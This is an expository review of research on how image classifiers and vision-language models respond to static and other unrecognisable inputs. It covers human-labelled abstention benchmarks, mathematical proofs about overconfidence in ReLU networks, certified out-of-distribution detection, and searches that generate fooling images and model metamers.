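People can easily recognise most of the must-abstain images. For example, a sculpture of a giraffe clearly depicts a giraffe, and abstaining is correct only because Lee and colleagues restricted the classes to realistic photographs. The images most like static are in the uncertain group, where heavy corruption can obscure the animal completely.

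For those images, online workers chose one of the ten mammals or a single option worded "None of the 10 mammals, uncertain, or unrecognizable". That option covers a clear picture of a truck, a blurred zebra and pure noise. To catch careless workers, the researchers mixed in clear pictures of objects such as cups and trucks, and discarded the answers of anyone who labelled one a mammal.

Lee and colleagues showed each image to 134 people so that the margin of error on each answer's share of the vote would be below 5 percentage points. Their calculation assumes that the true share is 1 in 11. If people are split evenly between an animal and abstaining, the margin is about 9 points, and reducing it to 5 would take about 400 people. The images people disagree on most therefore have the least precise labels.

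One objection to this design is that a corrupted photograph of an elephant is still a photograph of an elephant, so a model that recognises the elephant despite the corruption should get credit. If someone put an elephant in a dark room, let the model guess and then turned up the light, the guess could be right even though hardly anyone had seen the animal in the dark. Lee and colleagues reply that when a model has only a single image, its guess can't be checked this way. If corruption continues until only blackness or noise is left, any prediction must rest on the noise. They would first test whether a model is safe by human standards, and test for superhuman vision separately.

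To compare the model's probabilities with people's answers, they use the Hellinger distance. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common:

h(P, Q) = √[(√p_1 − √q_1)² + … + (√p_11 − √q_11)²] / √2

Here p_i is the share of people who choose option i, and q_i is the probability the model gives it. The options are ten mammals and abstaining. Suppose 60% of people call a blurred image a zebra and 40% abstain. The distance between their answers and those of a model that gives 90% to zebra and 10% to abstaining is 0.26. For a model that gives 60% to zebra and 40% to camel, the distance is 0.63, even though it gives zebra the same share as people do.

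Now suppose everyone abstains on an image of static. The distances for four possible models are:

| Model's answer to static | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| 100% tiger | 1 |
| 10% for each of the ten mammals | 1 |
| 1/11 for each mammal and for abstaining | 0.84 |
| 90% abstain, 10% tiger | 0.23 |

By this measure, a model that splits its probability evenly over the mammals is as wrong as one that is certain of a tiger. When everyone agrees on an answer, only the probability the model gives that answer matters, not how it divides the rest. Lee and colleagues chose the Hellinger distance partly because they wanted the rest to count. Their numerical example of this is mistaken, since both of its models have a distance of 0.67.

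They tested five network designs, each with eight ways of calculating the probability of abstaining. No combination did well in every category. One had a distance of 0.08 on ordinary photographs of the ten mammals but 0.997 on pictures of other things, because it almost never abstained. The lowest average over all categories, 0.522, came from the same network design with a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours in the training set, but this method raised the distance on ordinary photographs to 0.27. On the uncertain images, all the distances were between 0.54 and 0.77.

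Training on more varied pictures helped. A network pretrained on ImageNet averaged 0.322, although it was still at 0.76 on hybrids. Some of the pictures it was supposed to abstain on also came from ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise what they showed.

*VisAlign* also scores a model's actions. A model gets 1 point for naming the animal or abstaining when it should, 0 for abstaining when it should have named the animal, and −c for a wrong answer. Users choose c according to how serious a mistake would be for them. A model also gets 0 if it correctly names the original animal in an image that most people can't recognise, such as the dark elephant.

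With c, the penalty for each wrong answer, set to 450, the best of the 40 combinations scored −115,124. Its scores imply that it earned 526 points and gave 257 wrong answers. A program that always abstained would score at least 400 whatever the value of c, with one point for each must-abstain image, so it would beat the best combination once c reached 0.5. Using this kind of score to identify usable models therefore requires a minimum accuracy on clean images, like the one in the bird-or-bicycle contest.

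### Rejecting whatever the model gets wrong

In both of these designs, the right answer is the same for every model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, propose that it should depend on what the model has said. They are concerned with detectors, the checks that accept or reject an input before anyone relies on the model's answer. Conventional tests reward a detector for accepting every image from the model's usual validation set, even those the model misclassifies, and for rejecting images of new classes. Zhu and colleagues want the detector to accept an image if the model's answer matches what people expect and to reject it otherwise. They score it by its error rate:

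error rate = (right answers rejected + wrong answers accepted) / all images

Suppose a model classifies 700 of 1,000 images correctly. If the detector rejects 35 of the correctly classified images and accepts 90 of the misclassified ones, it makes 125 errors, an error rate of 12.5%.

Zhu and colleagues ran this test on 45 classifiers and eight datasets, and no newer detection method consistently beat the simplest one by a wide margin. The simplest method rejects images on which the classifier's confidence is low. With VGG19, an older network, it was wrong on 31.8% of images, while two newer methods were wrong on 33.7% and 68.3%. Such rankings depended heavily on the definition of success. In a more conventional comparison on another network, the simple method was 27.54% worse than a newer one when the detector was supposed to accept misclassified images, and 16.55% better when it only had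 to accept correctly classified ones.

This proposal handles static without anyone having to say what the static is. If a digit classifier labels it a 7, or any other digit, the answer doesn't match what people expect, so the detector should reject it. If the model can only choose between "1" and "not a 1" and outputs "not a 1", people agree, so the detector should accept the answer.

But Zhu and colleagues used the labels of existing datasets in place of people's expectations, so a corrupted copy of a photograph keeps the label of the original. If noise has removed every trace of a lion, "lion" still counts as correct and the detector should accept it, whereas *VisAlign* would give that answer no credit. For images partway between a photograph and static, the proposal therefore still depends on a judgement about what people can see.

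### Questions with no answer

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 use images or questions designed so that the right response is to abstain. Most are for vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. *Dr. No* (2026) uses one such test, MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable multiple-choice question with an unsolvable version. In some pairs, the unsolvable version lacks the correct option. MM-UPD's strictest measure gives credit only if the model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one, so a model that always abstains or never abstains scores zero.

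*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) applied the same idea to 1,404 pairs of videos about physics, where one change to the scene makes the outcome impossible to determine. All 16 models were poor at abstaining unless prompted to do so. The best scored 0.292 on a measure that requires both answering when the outcome can be determined and abstaining when it can't. Yet a linear readout of the models' internal activity could often separate answerable from unanswerable videos, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, and the researchers could make a model abstain more or less often by altering the activity in one layer. At least some of the failures therefore came from how the models turned this internal information into an answer.

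Other tests found similar problems. In *VisionTrap* (2025), which asks unanswerable questions about surreal pictures, the open model LLaVA failed to abstain in 99% of cases when given a list of answers to choose from. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) gave models spatial questions about scenes with hidden objects or misleading viewpoints. No model exceeded 55% on both precision and recall, meaning that models either abstained on many questions that were answerable or answered many that were not. *Mirage Probes* (2026) describes earlier work in which vision-language models confidently answered questions about an image that nobody had supplied. Many of the answers were correct, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model has used the image.

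The same method would work for static. An evaluator could pair a handwritten 7 with a twin made of the same pixels in random order, and would know without asking anyone that the model should answer "7" to the first and abstain on the second. Most existing tests, however, use pictures that people can recognise, and check whether the model notices that something needed for the answer is missing. A model could do well on these tests and still report digits in noise. Vision-language models can also correctly reply that the picture shows random noise, which a classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot do.

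## Mathematical proofs about confidence far from the training data

Mathematicians can sometimes prove how confident a network will be on a whole class of inputs without anyone having to identify the inputs. The proofs require only the network's structure and weights. Mathematicians usually treat equal probabilities for every possible answer as the correct output on inputs far from the training data.

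### Why confidence grows with distance

Many image classifiers are built from simple units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In the best-known result, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that such a network assigns nearly 100% confidence to some class on almost any input if the input is multiplied by a large enough number.

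For a given input, some units output zero and the others pass their number on. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to a linear formula for each logit:

f_k(x) = v_k · x + a_k

Here v_k · x is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with one set of weights for each class k, and a_k is a constant. There are only finitely many patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, each with its own weights and constants.

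Now multiply x by a growing factor α. The inputs αx lie on a straight line that runs outwards from the all-black image. Each region is convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so the line can't come back to a region it has left. Since there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one for good. There, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

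f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α(v_k · x − v_j · x) + (a_k − a_j)

If class k has the largest weighted sum, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and softmax pushes its confidence towards 1.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very mild condition. Under this assumption, for almost every x and every ε > 0, some α makes the network give one class a probability of at least 1 − ε. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and these have zero volume.

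A classifier with two classes and logits 2a and a shows how fast this happens. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−a)):

| a | Logits | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 10 and 5 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 20 and 10 | 99.995% |

Dividing all the logits by a constant is a common way to make a classifier less confident, but here it only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence is high on these inputs far from the training data.

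### The box of pixel values

Real images can't get arbitrarily far from the training data, because their pixel values are limited. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, multiplying a mid-grey pixel by 10 gives 5, which is not a valid value. The theorem describes what happens far outside the range from 0 to 1, so it doesn't prove that a network will be confident on static, which lies within that range like every other image. Searches have, however, found fooling images within the range.

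Hein and colleagues measured how far outside the range of valid pixel values they had to go to make the network 99.9% confident. They multiplied random static by increasing factors until the network reached that confidence, then brought the result back into range by changing every value above 1 to 1.

| Training images | Median factor needed | Share still above 95% confidence back in the box |
|---|---|---|
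| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, 100 classes) | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The images in the last column are no longer typical static, so that column doesn't show that the theorem applies inside the box. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values are at the maximum, and the picture is mostly white with coloured specks. On noise that had never left the box, average confidence was 82.5% for the CIFAR-10 network and 46.3% for the MNIST one. Both are far above an even split, but they are measurements and don't follow from the theorem.

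Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise and on the worst images an attack could find near it. Error rates on ordinary test images changed by less than half a percentage point. The factor needed for MNIST rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10^15, but for CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. Such training can delay the effect but can't remove it, because the network is still piecewise linear.

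### Networks that stay unsure

Radial basis function networks, an older design, behave differently. Each logit is a sum of terms that shrink rapidly as the input moves away from a training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches zero, so the logits are nearly equal and the network gives each class nearly the same probability.

Many newer networks include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard average and spread. This cancels most of the effect of multiplying the input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded, however far the input is from the training data. The proof depends on how the network is trained, and they showed that without assumptions about training, weights that fit the training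 data as well as possible can still produce unlimited outputs. Bounded outputs can still give high confidence, since a gap of 10 between two logits, when there are only two, gives 99.995% confidence.

Bayesian networks, which average the predictions of many plausible sets of weights instead of using just one, have a similar limitation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that even an approximation to this averaging that takes little compute stops confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data. But *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) says that with two classes, confidence there approaches a constant below 100% that may not be close to 50%.

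Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, achieved an even split by combining an ordinary classifier with two estimates of how common an image is:

p(y | x) = [q(y | x) · in(x) + (1/M) · out(x)] / [in(x) + out(x)]

Here q(y | x) is the ordinary classifier's probability for class y, M is the number of classes, in(x) estimates how common x is among images for the task, and out(x) estimates how common it is among all other images. Each estimate is a sum of 100 bell-shaped curves. The training procedure keeps every curve in out(x) wider than every curve in in(x). A narrow bell curve falls off faster than a wide one, so far from the data out(x) is much larger than in(x), and the formula gives each class a probability close to 1/M. For any ε, Meinke and Hein can calculate a distance beyond which no class gets more than (1 + ε)/M. With ten classes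 and ε = 0.1, that limit is 11%.

### Guarantees around particular images

Their second guarantee also works inside the box. It limits the confidence on every image in a ball of some radius around a chosen image. To certify a maximum of 11% with ten classes, they must show that out(x) is at least 89 times in(x) throughout the ball. They did this for balls centred on 200 images of static for each of five datasets, using a distance measure adapted to how the training images vary. Some images in the balls looked quite different from the original static, but no ball contained a training or test image.

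Ordinary tests on static can miss nearby images on which a model is overconfident. A standard CIFAR-10 network separated random static from real photographs well, with an AUROC of 0.968. When Meinke and Hein searched each of the same balls for the image that received the highest confidence, the network's AUROC fell to 0. Their own model's AUROC was 1 under the same search.

The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly. The error rate rose from 5.6% to 5.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 23.3% to 25.9% on CIFAR-100. However, the model also gave 5.3% of the real CIFAR-10 test photographs a confidence below 11%, so a threshold at that level would reject them too.

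Bell curves are too crude to separate a photograph of a dog from one of a chimpanzee. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) therefore uses interval bounds, which track the lowest and highest possible value of every unit through the network. A tiny example network from *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method. It has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 1. One unit computes x_1 + x_2, which lies between 0 and 2. The other computes x_1 − x_2, which lies between −1 and 1, or between 0 and 1 after the ReLU. The output adds the two, so its upper bound is 3. Its true maximum is 2, because the two units can't reach their highest values at the same time. The bound is valid but loose, and the looseness builds up in deep networks.

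Bitterwolf and colleagues trained networks to keep these bounds low around a large collection of images from outside the task. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, which is not a CIFAR-10 class, they could guarantee that the network would give no class more than 22.7% confidence, even if every pixel value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255.

The table gives their results on new images. AUROC is the chance that a real test image gets a higher confidence than an outside image. The guaranteed version assigns each outside image the highest confidence that the bounds allow anywhere in its region.

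| Task | Largest change per value | Accuracy, ordinary and certified network | Guaranteed AUROC, static | Guaranteed AUROC, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 76 steps | 99.4%, 98.7% | 1.000 | 0.033 (letters) |
| SVHN | 7 steps | 95.5%, 96.3% | 0.998 | 0.973 (CIFAR-100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 90.1%, 90.1% | 0.953 | 0.423 (CIFAR-100) |

Static is the easiest case and the letters are the hardest, since a change of 76 steps per pixel can greatly alter a handwritten letter. The CIFAR-10 comparison also makes the method look better than it should, because both networks were fairly shallow, which keeps the bounds usable, while deeper networks reach about 95% accuracy.

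Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) avoided this problem in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* by certifying only a small second network, which estimates the probability s that an image belongs to the task. With K classes, the system's confidence can't exceed 1/K + s(K − 1)/K. If the bounds show that s stays below 0.1 around an image and there are ten classes, no class can get more than 19%, whatever the main classifier outputs. They also forced the small network's final weights to be negative, so that as the input is scaled up, the linear growth that makes ordinary ReLU networks overconfident drives s towards zero and lowers the system's confidence.

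Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, compared with 95.01% for an ordinary network. But the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.533 for photographs of house numbers and 0.382 for smoothed noise, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Better proofs would hardly improve these figures, because real attacks lowered the scores to 0.541 and 0.388. On larger photographs of animals, the guaranteed scores were between 0.527 and 0.674.

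Each certified region is tiny, like the neighbourhoods used to measure robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 it contains less than one part in 10^5,250 of the input space, and even for MNIST, with its 76 steps, less than one part in 10^175. If nearly all of a random sample of static passes, nearly all static would pass, but testers could learn how a classifier treats typical static just by running the classifier on the sample. The certificate adds protection against rare bad images close to the sampled ones.

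### Certified results from 2025 and 2026

Athavale and colleagues prove a property over a whole box of inputs instead of around chosen images. The property is that if two inputs differ by less than a set amount and the network is highly confident about both, it gives them the same class. Earlier tools for this kind of proof could handle networks with 15 ReLUs. The new tool handled networks with 500 ReLUs and inputs of up to 561 numbers, fewer than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Networks that recognise photographs have far more ReLUs.

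Randomised smoothing scales better because it needs only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the results, so a small change to the input can't shift the combined result much. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used it to certify detectors of any architecture without extra training, though again only near a given input. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, found that leading detectors were still highly vulnerable to small perturbations. Their smoothed detector beat earlier ones by up to 40 AUROC points, but they describe its resistance to attacks as empirical.

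*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) defines a guarantee that an attack can shift confidence by at most γ on any input. If a correct answer's confidence were more than 2γ above an incorrect answer's, no such attack could reverse their order. None of the paper's confidence measures met this guarantee with a γ small enough to be useful.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, certify a language model's outputs instead. They bound the probability that, say, a customer support bot produces text unrelated to its job, even under attack. To use this method, someone has to define the bot's job but doesn't have to decide what a gibberish prompt means.

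### What people still have to decide

None of the low-confidence guarantees requires anyone to label static. But people choose which property to prove, and a system can satisfy it while failing at what they care about. For example, a classifier that labelled all static as a 1 with 99% confidence could pass Athavale and colleagues' test, because its answers would be consistent.

The certificate in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) limits how often a detector rejects familiar inputs by mistake. When a simulated attacker made unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones, the limit held and these mistakes became slightly rarer, but the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%.

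Someone also has to choose the outside images for training. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 50 million small photographs. They had removed the CIFAR images, but some of the remaining photographs still showed CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs. The network was therefore trained to recognise dogs in one collection but give low confidence on them in the other. When training required low bounds on confidence for the whole collection, AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images fell to 0.700, compared with 0.843 for an ordinary network. Requiring them for only the easiest 80% of the collection raised it to 0.856. Checking a collection for known classes is a kind of labelling, though random static doesn't need it.

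Guarantees about accuracy also need labels. *CalCErt* (2026) uses validation data to estimate the share of a medical image classifier's answers that are right, then certifies how closely the classifier's confidence matches that share. Its performance dropped when the images came from a different source.

Finally, a proof is only as reliable as the software that carries it out. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), Tobler, Syeda and Murray found that attackers could exploit errors in earlier certification programs. They wrote a new one in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check that a program meets its specification.

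## Experiments that search for inputs a model misreads

A search works on almost any model, whereas a proof about confidence covers a whole region of inputs but only works for networks simple enough to analyse. In the simplest kind of search, a program makes a small change to an image, runs the model on the result, and keeps the change if the model's score for a chosen class goes up. After thousands of rounds, researchers judge by eye whether the image resembles that class.

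### The fooling images of 2014

Nguyen and colleagues ran the best-known searches on two networks. LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, misclassified 0.94% of test images. AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, misclassified 42.6%.

The experiments mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, a search loosely modelled on natural selection. For each class, the algorithm stores the image that has so far received the highest confidence. At each step it picks a stored image at random, alters it slightly and runs the network on the result. The altered image replaces the stored image for any class in which it receives higher confidence. A single run therefore searches for images for every class at once.

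The program could store an image in two ways. The direct encoding is a list of pixel values, which starts as random static. Each mutation changes some of the values independently, so the image still looks like static. The indirect encoding is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. If the network applies a sine wave to the vertical position, the picture repeats from top to bottom. A single mutation to the network can change the whole pattern. Visitors to Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures by choosing favourites, had already used this encoding to make recognisable objects, and AlexNet often labelled those sensibly. Nguyen and colleagues hoped that their search would produce recognisable objects too.

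It mostly produced static and abstract patterns:

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Direct (static) | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Indirect (patterns) | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Direct (static) | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Indirect (patterns) | 5,000 | 88.11% |

In fewer than 50 generations, the search found static that LeNet classified as each digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet gave static 99% confidence for only 45 of its 1,000 classes, but it was about as confident in the patterns as in real photographs. Its median confidence was 86.7% on photographs that it classified correctly and slightly higher on the patterns, so a threshold that rejected half of the patterns would also reject more than half of those photographs.

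A third method, gradient ascent, requires access to the network's weights. It works like the fast gradient sign method, but raises the probability of a chosen class and takes many steps. It started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99% confidence. When Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on extreme pixel values, the images became more recognisable and the average confidence dropped to 98.6%.

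The researchers had suspected that digit networks were easy to fool because MNIST is small. The patterns were least successful at fooling networks in the dog and cat classes, which ImageNet divides into many breeds. One possible explanation is that having more training images of these animals might make a network harder to fool. Another is that a pattern that raises the score for one spaniel breed may also raise the scores for other spaniels, so softmax splits the probability among them.

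For static, at least, much of the difference came from how long the search ran. Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated the AlexNet experiment in *SPOOF* (2025). With about 8,000 tries per class, as in the original, the median confidence was 25.89%, close to the 2014 figure. With 50,000 tries and a larger population of images, it was 99.91%.

Many of the patterns contained some feature of the class the network assigned to them. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Removing some copies of a repeated feature often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the networks tended to learn parts and textures rather than overall structure. The researchers relied on their own judgement that the images were unrecognisable, which others later tested by asking people to guess the labels.

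Some of these features worked on more than one network. A second ImageNet network with the same design but different random starting weights gave 64% of the patterns the same label as the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which differ in design, the figure was about 19%, far above the 0.1% expected from random labelling. Averaging the confidence of three different networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

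### Retraining with fooling images as a class

An obvious remedy is to train on fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues put patterns that had fooled the first network into an extra class, trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, and ran the search again.

For digits, the new class started with 6,000 patterns. After each search, the researchers added 1,000 more and trained another network. The median confidence reached by the search dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but recovered both times. By the fifteenth network, about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and the median was still 99.15%.

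For ImageNet, Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. This time median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, with no loss of accuracy on photographs. Retraining with fewer patterns did not prevent fooling. They suspected that retraining worked better here because patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits.

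But the retrained network had partly learned to detect the drawing method. Given 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, it put 45 in the fooling class. The drop to 11.7% therefore shows resistance to one kind of pattern, and a search that uses a different drawing method might still fool the network.

Nguyen and colleagues thought a model that also estimates how common an input is might be harder to fool, since it could lower its confidence on rare inputs. At the time, such models did not work well on large photographs. Meinke and Hein later combined a classifier with two such estimates, following the same idea.

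### Model metamers

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, turned noise into images that produce nearly the same numbers inside a network as a particular photograph does. This is a stricter condition than the one for a fooling image, which only has to get a high score at the network's output. They call their images model metamers, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli, such as two mixtures of light, that look identical to people.

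Metamers are possible because layers discard information. If a layer adds two pixel values, for example, the pairs (3, 5) and (7, 1) both give 8, so later layers receive the same value for both. Any recognition system has to ignore some differences, such as changes in the direction of the light on a face. The experiment tests whether a network ignores the same differences as people.

Feather and colleagues first recorded a layer's activations, meaning all the numbers it outputs, for a natural image. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 24,000 steps to make this error as small as possible:

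error = ‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Here A is the list of activations for the natural image, A′ is the list for the adjusted noise, and the bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector. The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original image's far more closely than those of randomly paired images matched each other, and if the network assigned the metamer and the original to the same class. In the networks they tested, a close match at one layer also meant a close match at every later layer.

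People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 icons, such as a bear or a bicycle, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. With natural images, people scored 88.8% in an earlier laboratory version, and the online participants did at least as well. For most models, people could fully recognise metamers matched at the early layers, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition declined through the middle layers and was close to chance at the last ones, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these images as reliably as the originals.

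The decline appeared in all ten standard image networks, including five trained on larger collections than the usual 1.3 million photographs. It also appeared in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely less on texture. Two speech networks gave similar results when people had to identify a word from a list of 793. In the laboratory, people identified 86.3% of natural words but far fewer of the metamers matched at late layers.

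The image test gave people little time and no way to answer "none of these". They might have recognised a few more metamers with longer viewing. But their wrong answers to late-layer images showed no consistent pattern, so the images probably contained little information that people could use to recognise them.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns to give perturbed images their original labels, made metamers considerably easier for people to recognise, but training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images.

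Resistance to attack did not fully explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, robustness correlated only weakly with how recognisable the metamers were (0.31, not statistically significant). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better than those of the other. Robust accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a network responds to unrecognisable images, even when the test uses images optimised for that network.

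Other networks mostly failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard network. They did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks, and in general, the metamers that other networks recognised were also the ones people recognised. Feather and colleagues concluded that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore. Individual people may have such peculiarities too, and nobody can generate metamers for a human brain to find out. But Feather and colleagues argued that a recognition system need not have so many, because changes to training and design had reduced them in networks.

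*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes metamers made to match several networks at once. Late-layer metamers made with convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, became recognisable, but those made with standard vision transformers, a newer design that compares patches from all over the image, did not. Metamers from a group of adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to classify them. Lukas and colleagues measured recognition with other networks rather than with people, so their results are better evidence about what networks share than about human vision.

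### Photographs that turn into noise

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) pushed photographs towards noise. Each step had to keep the model's original, correct label and leave the image at least a set distance from the photograph. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network still gave the right class with about 100% confidence, even when the changes were as large as the image content.

A second network, which had played no part in the search, still named 48.5% of these images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. When Borji instead added random noise of the same size, the second network named only about 15% correctly. The altered photographs therefore still contained information about the originals that at least one other network could use. A pilot also found a gap between people and the first network, but its five participants were too few to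 show how much people could still see.

Detectors that flag low confidence detected none of the altered images. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of its training images detected all of them, until Borji adapted the search to evade it as well. Metamers suggest why this is possible. If an unrecognisable image produces nearly the same activations as a photograph at some layer, a detector that reads only that layer or later ones can barely distinguish the two. Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success either.

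### Vision transformers

Gupta and colleagues repeated the 2014 searches on AlexNet and also ran them on ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They introduced a simpler search, SPOOF, which starts with a black image, picks one colour value of one pixel at random and replaces it with a random value. SPOOF keeps the change if the network's confidence in the target class rises. It makes 50,000 such attempts per class and needs only the network's output probabilities.

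The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The first figure in each cell is for the original network, and the second is for a version retrained with an extra class of fooling images.

| Network | Patterns | Static | SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.8%, 84.0% | 99.9%, 99.7% | 96.9%, 97.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.6%, 60.1% | 79.5%, 2.6% | 98.0%, 99.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.5%, 75.4% | 99.5%, 99.95% | 99.6%, 99.99% |

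The transformer was the easiest network to fool, both with static and with SPOOF. SPOOF reached a median confidence of 95% on it after 13,700 attempts. The finished images were still almost entirely black, with 3.6% of their pixels changed. The medians don't reflect some failures on the older networks, where SPOOF's average confidence was 75% for AlexNet and 80% for ResNet-50. Its average on the transformer was 99.4%.

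Retraining clearly helped in only one case, ResNet-50 against static. However, Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. If the earlier layers produce similar features for static and for photographs, a new last layer can't separate them. SPOOF also got three times as many attempts on the retrained networks as on the originals. The experiment therefore shows that retraining only the last layer does not reliably work, but it did not test whether full retraining would protect a transformer.

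### Vision-language models

CLIP, a model widely used for image search, has no fixed list of classes. It converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, and training makes an image's embedding point in roughly the same direction as its caption's. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Freiberger (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, found images that each scored highly for many captions, although people saw nothing in them that matched.

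In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a white image and used the same trial-and-error method to match it to a single caption, such as "a photo of an Irish water spaniel", keeping each change that raised the similarity. With an open version of CLIP, the chosen caption ranked first among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases, after changes to about 440 of the image's 150,528 colour values. People would see a white square with some coloured dots. The average similarity of these images to their captions was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the same things.

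Captions from a collection of everyday photographs ranked first in 87.6% of cases. The method also worked on DINOv3, which learns from images without captions. The target there was the average embedding of 50 photographs of a class. The success rate fell with model size, from 96.5% for the smallest of three versions to 85.8% for the middle one and 72.5% for the largest. The largest may be harder to fool, or it may just need more than the 50,000 attempts that each version got, as AlexNet did with static.

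There is less evidence on models that answer questions in sentences. *Towards a Systematic Evaluation of Hallucinations in Large-Vision Language Models* (2024) gave such models random noise in place of a picture. They were good at saying no when asked directly about objects, but their performance dropped by an average of 59% to 60% on harder questions about visual context or hypothetical changes. Those models are now two years old and nobody had optimised the noise to mislead them, so a search for inputs that mislead a current chat model would be a stronger test.

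### What a successful search shows

These experiments prove that misread images exist and that a simple program can find them for many models. They don't show how common such images are, because the search uses rises in the model's confidence score as feedback, which can lead it to even very rare images. Similarly, a lock with six ten-digit wheels has only one working combination in a million, but if each wheel clicks at the right digit, anyone can open it in at most 60 tries.

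Gupta and colleagues tested this in *SPOOK* with white images that had as many changed values as the successful ones, but with the positions and values chosen at random. The model ranked the target first only about as often as chance would predict. The images that a search finds are also not a representative sample of all misread images. Feather and colleagues note that their method may find some kinds of metamer more readily than others.

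A failed search proves even less than a successful one, because a longer search might succeed. In 2014, AlexNet looked fairly resistant to being fooled by images that look like static, until a longer search raised its median confidence in its labels for such images from 26% to nearly 100%.

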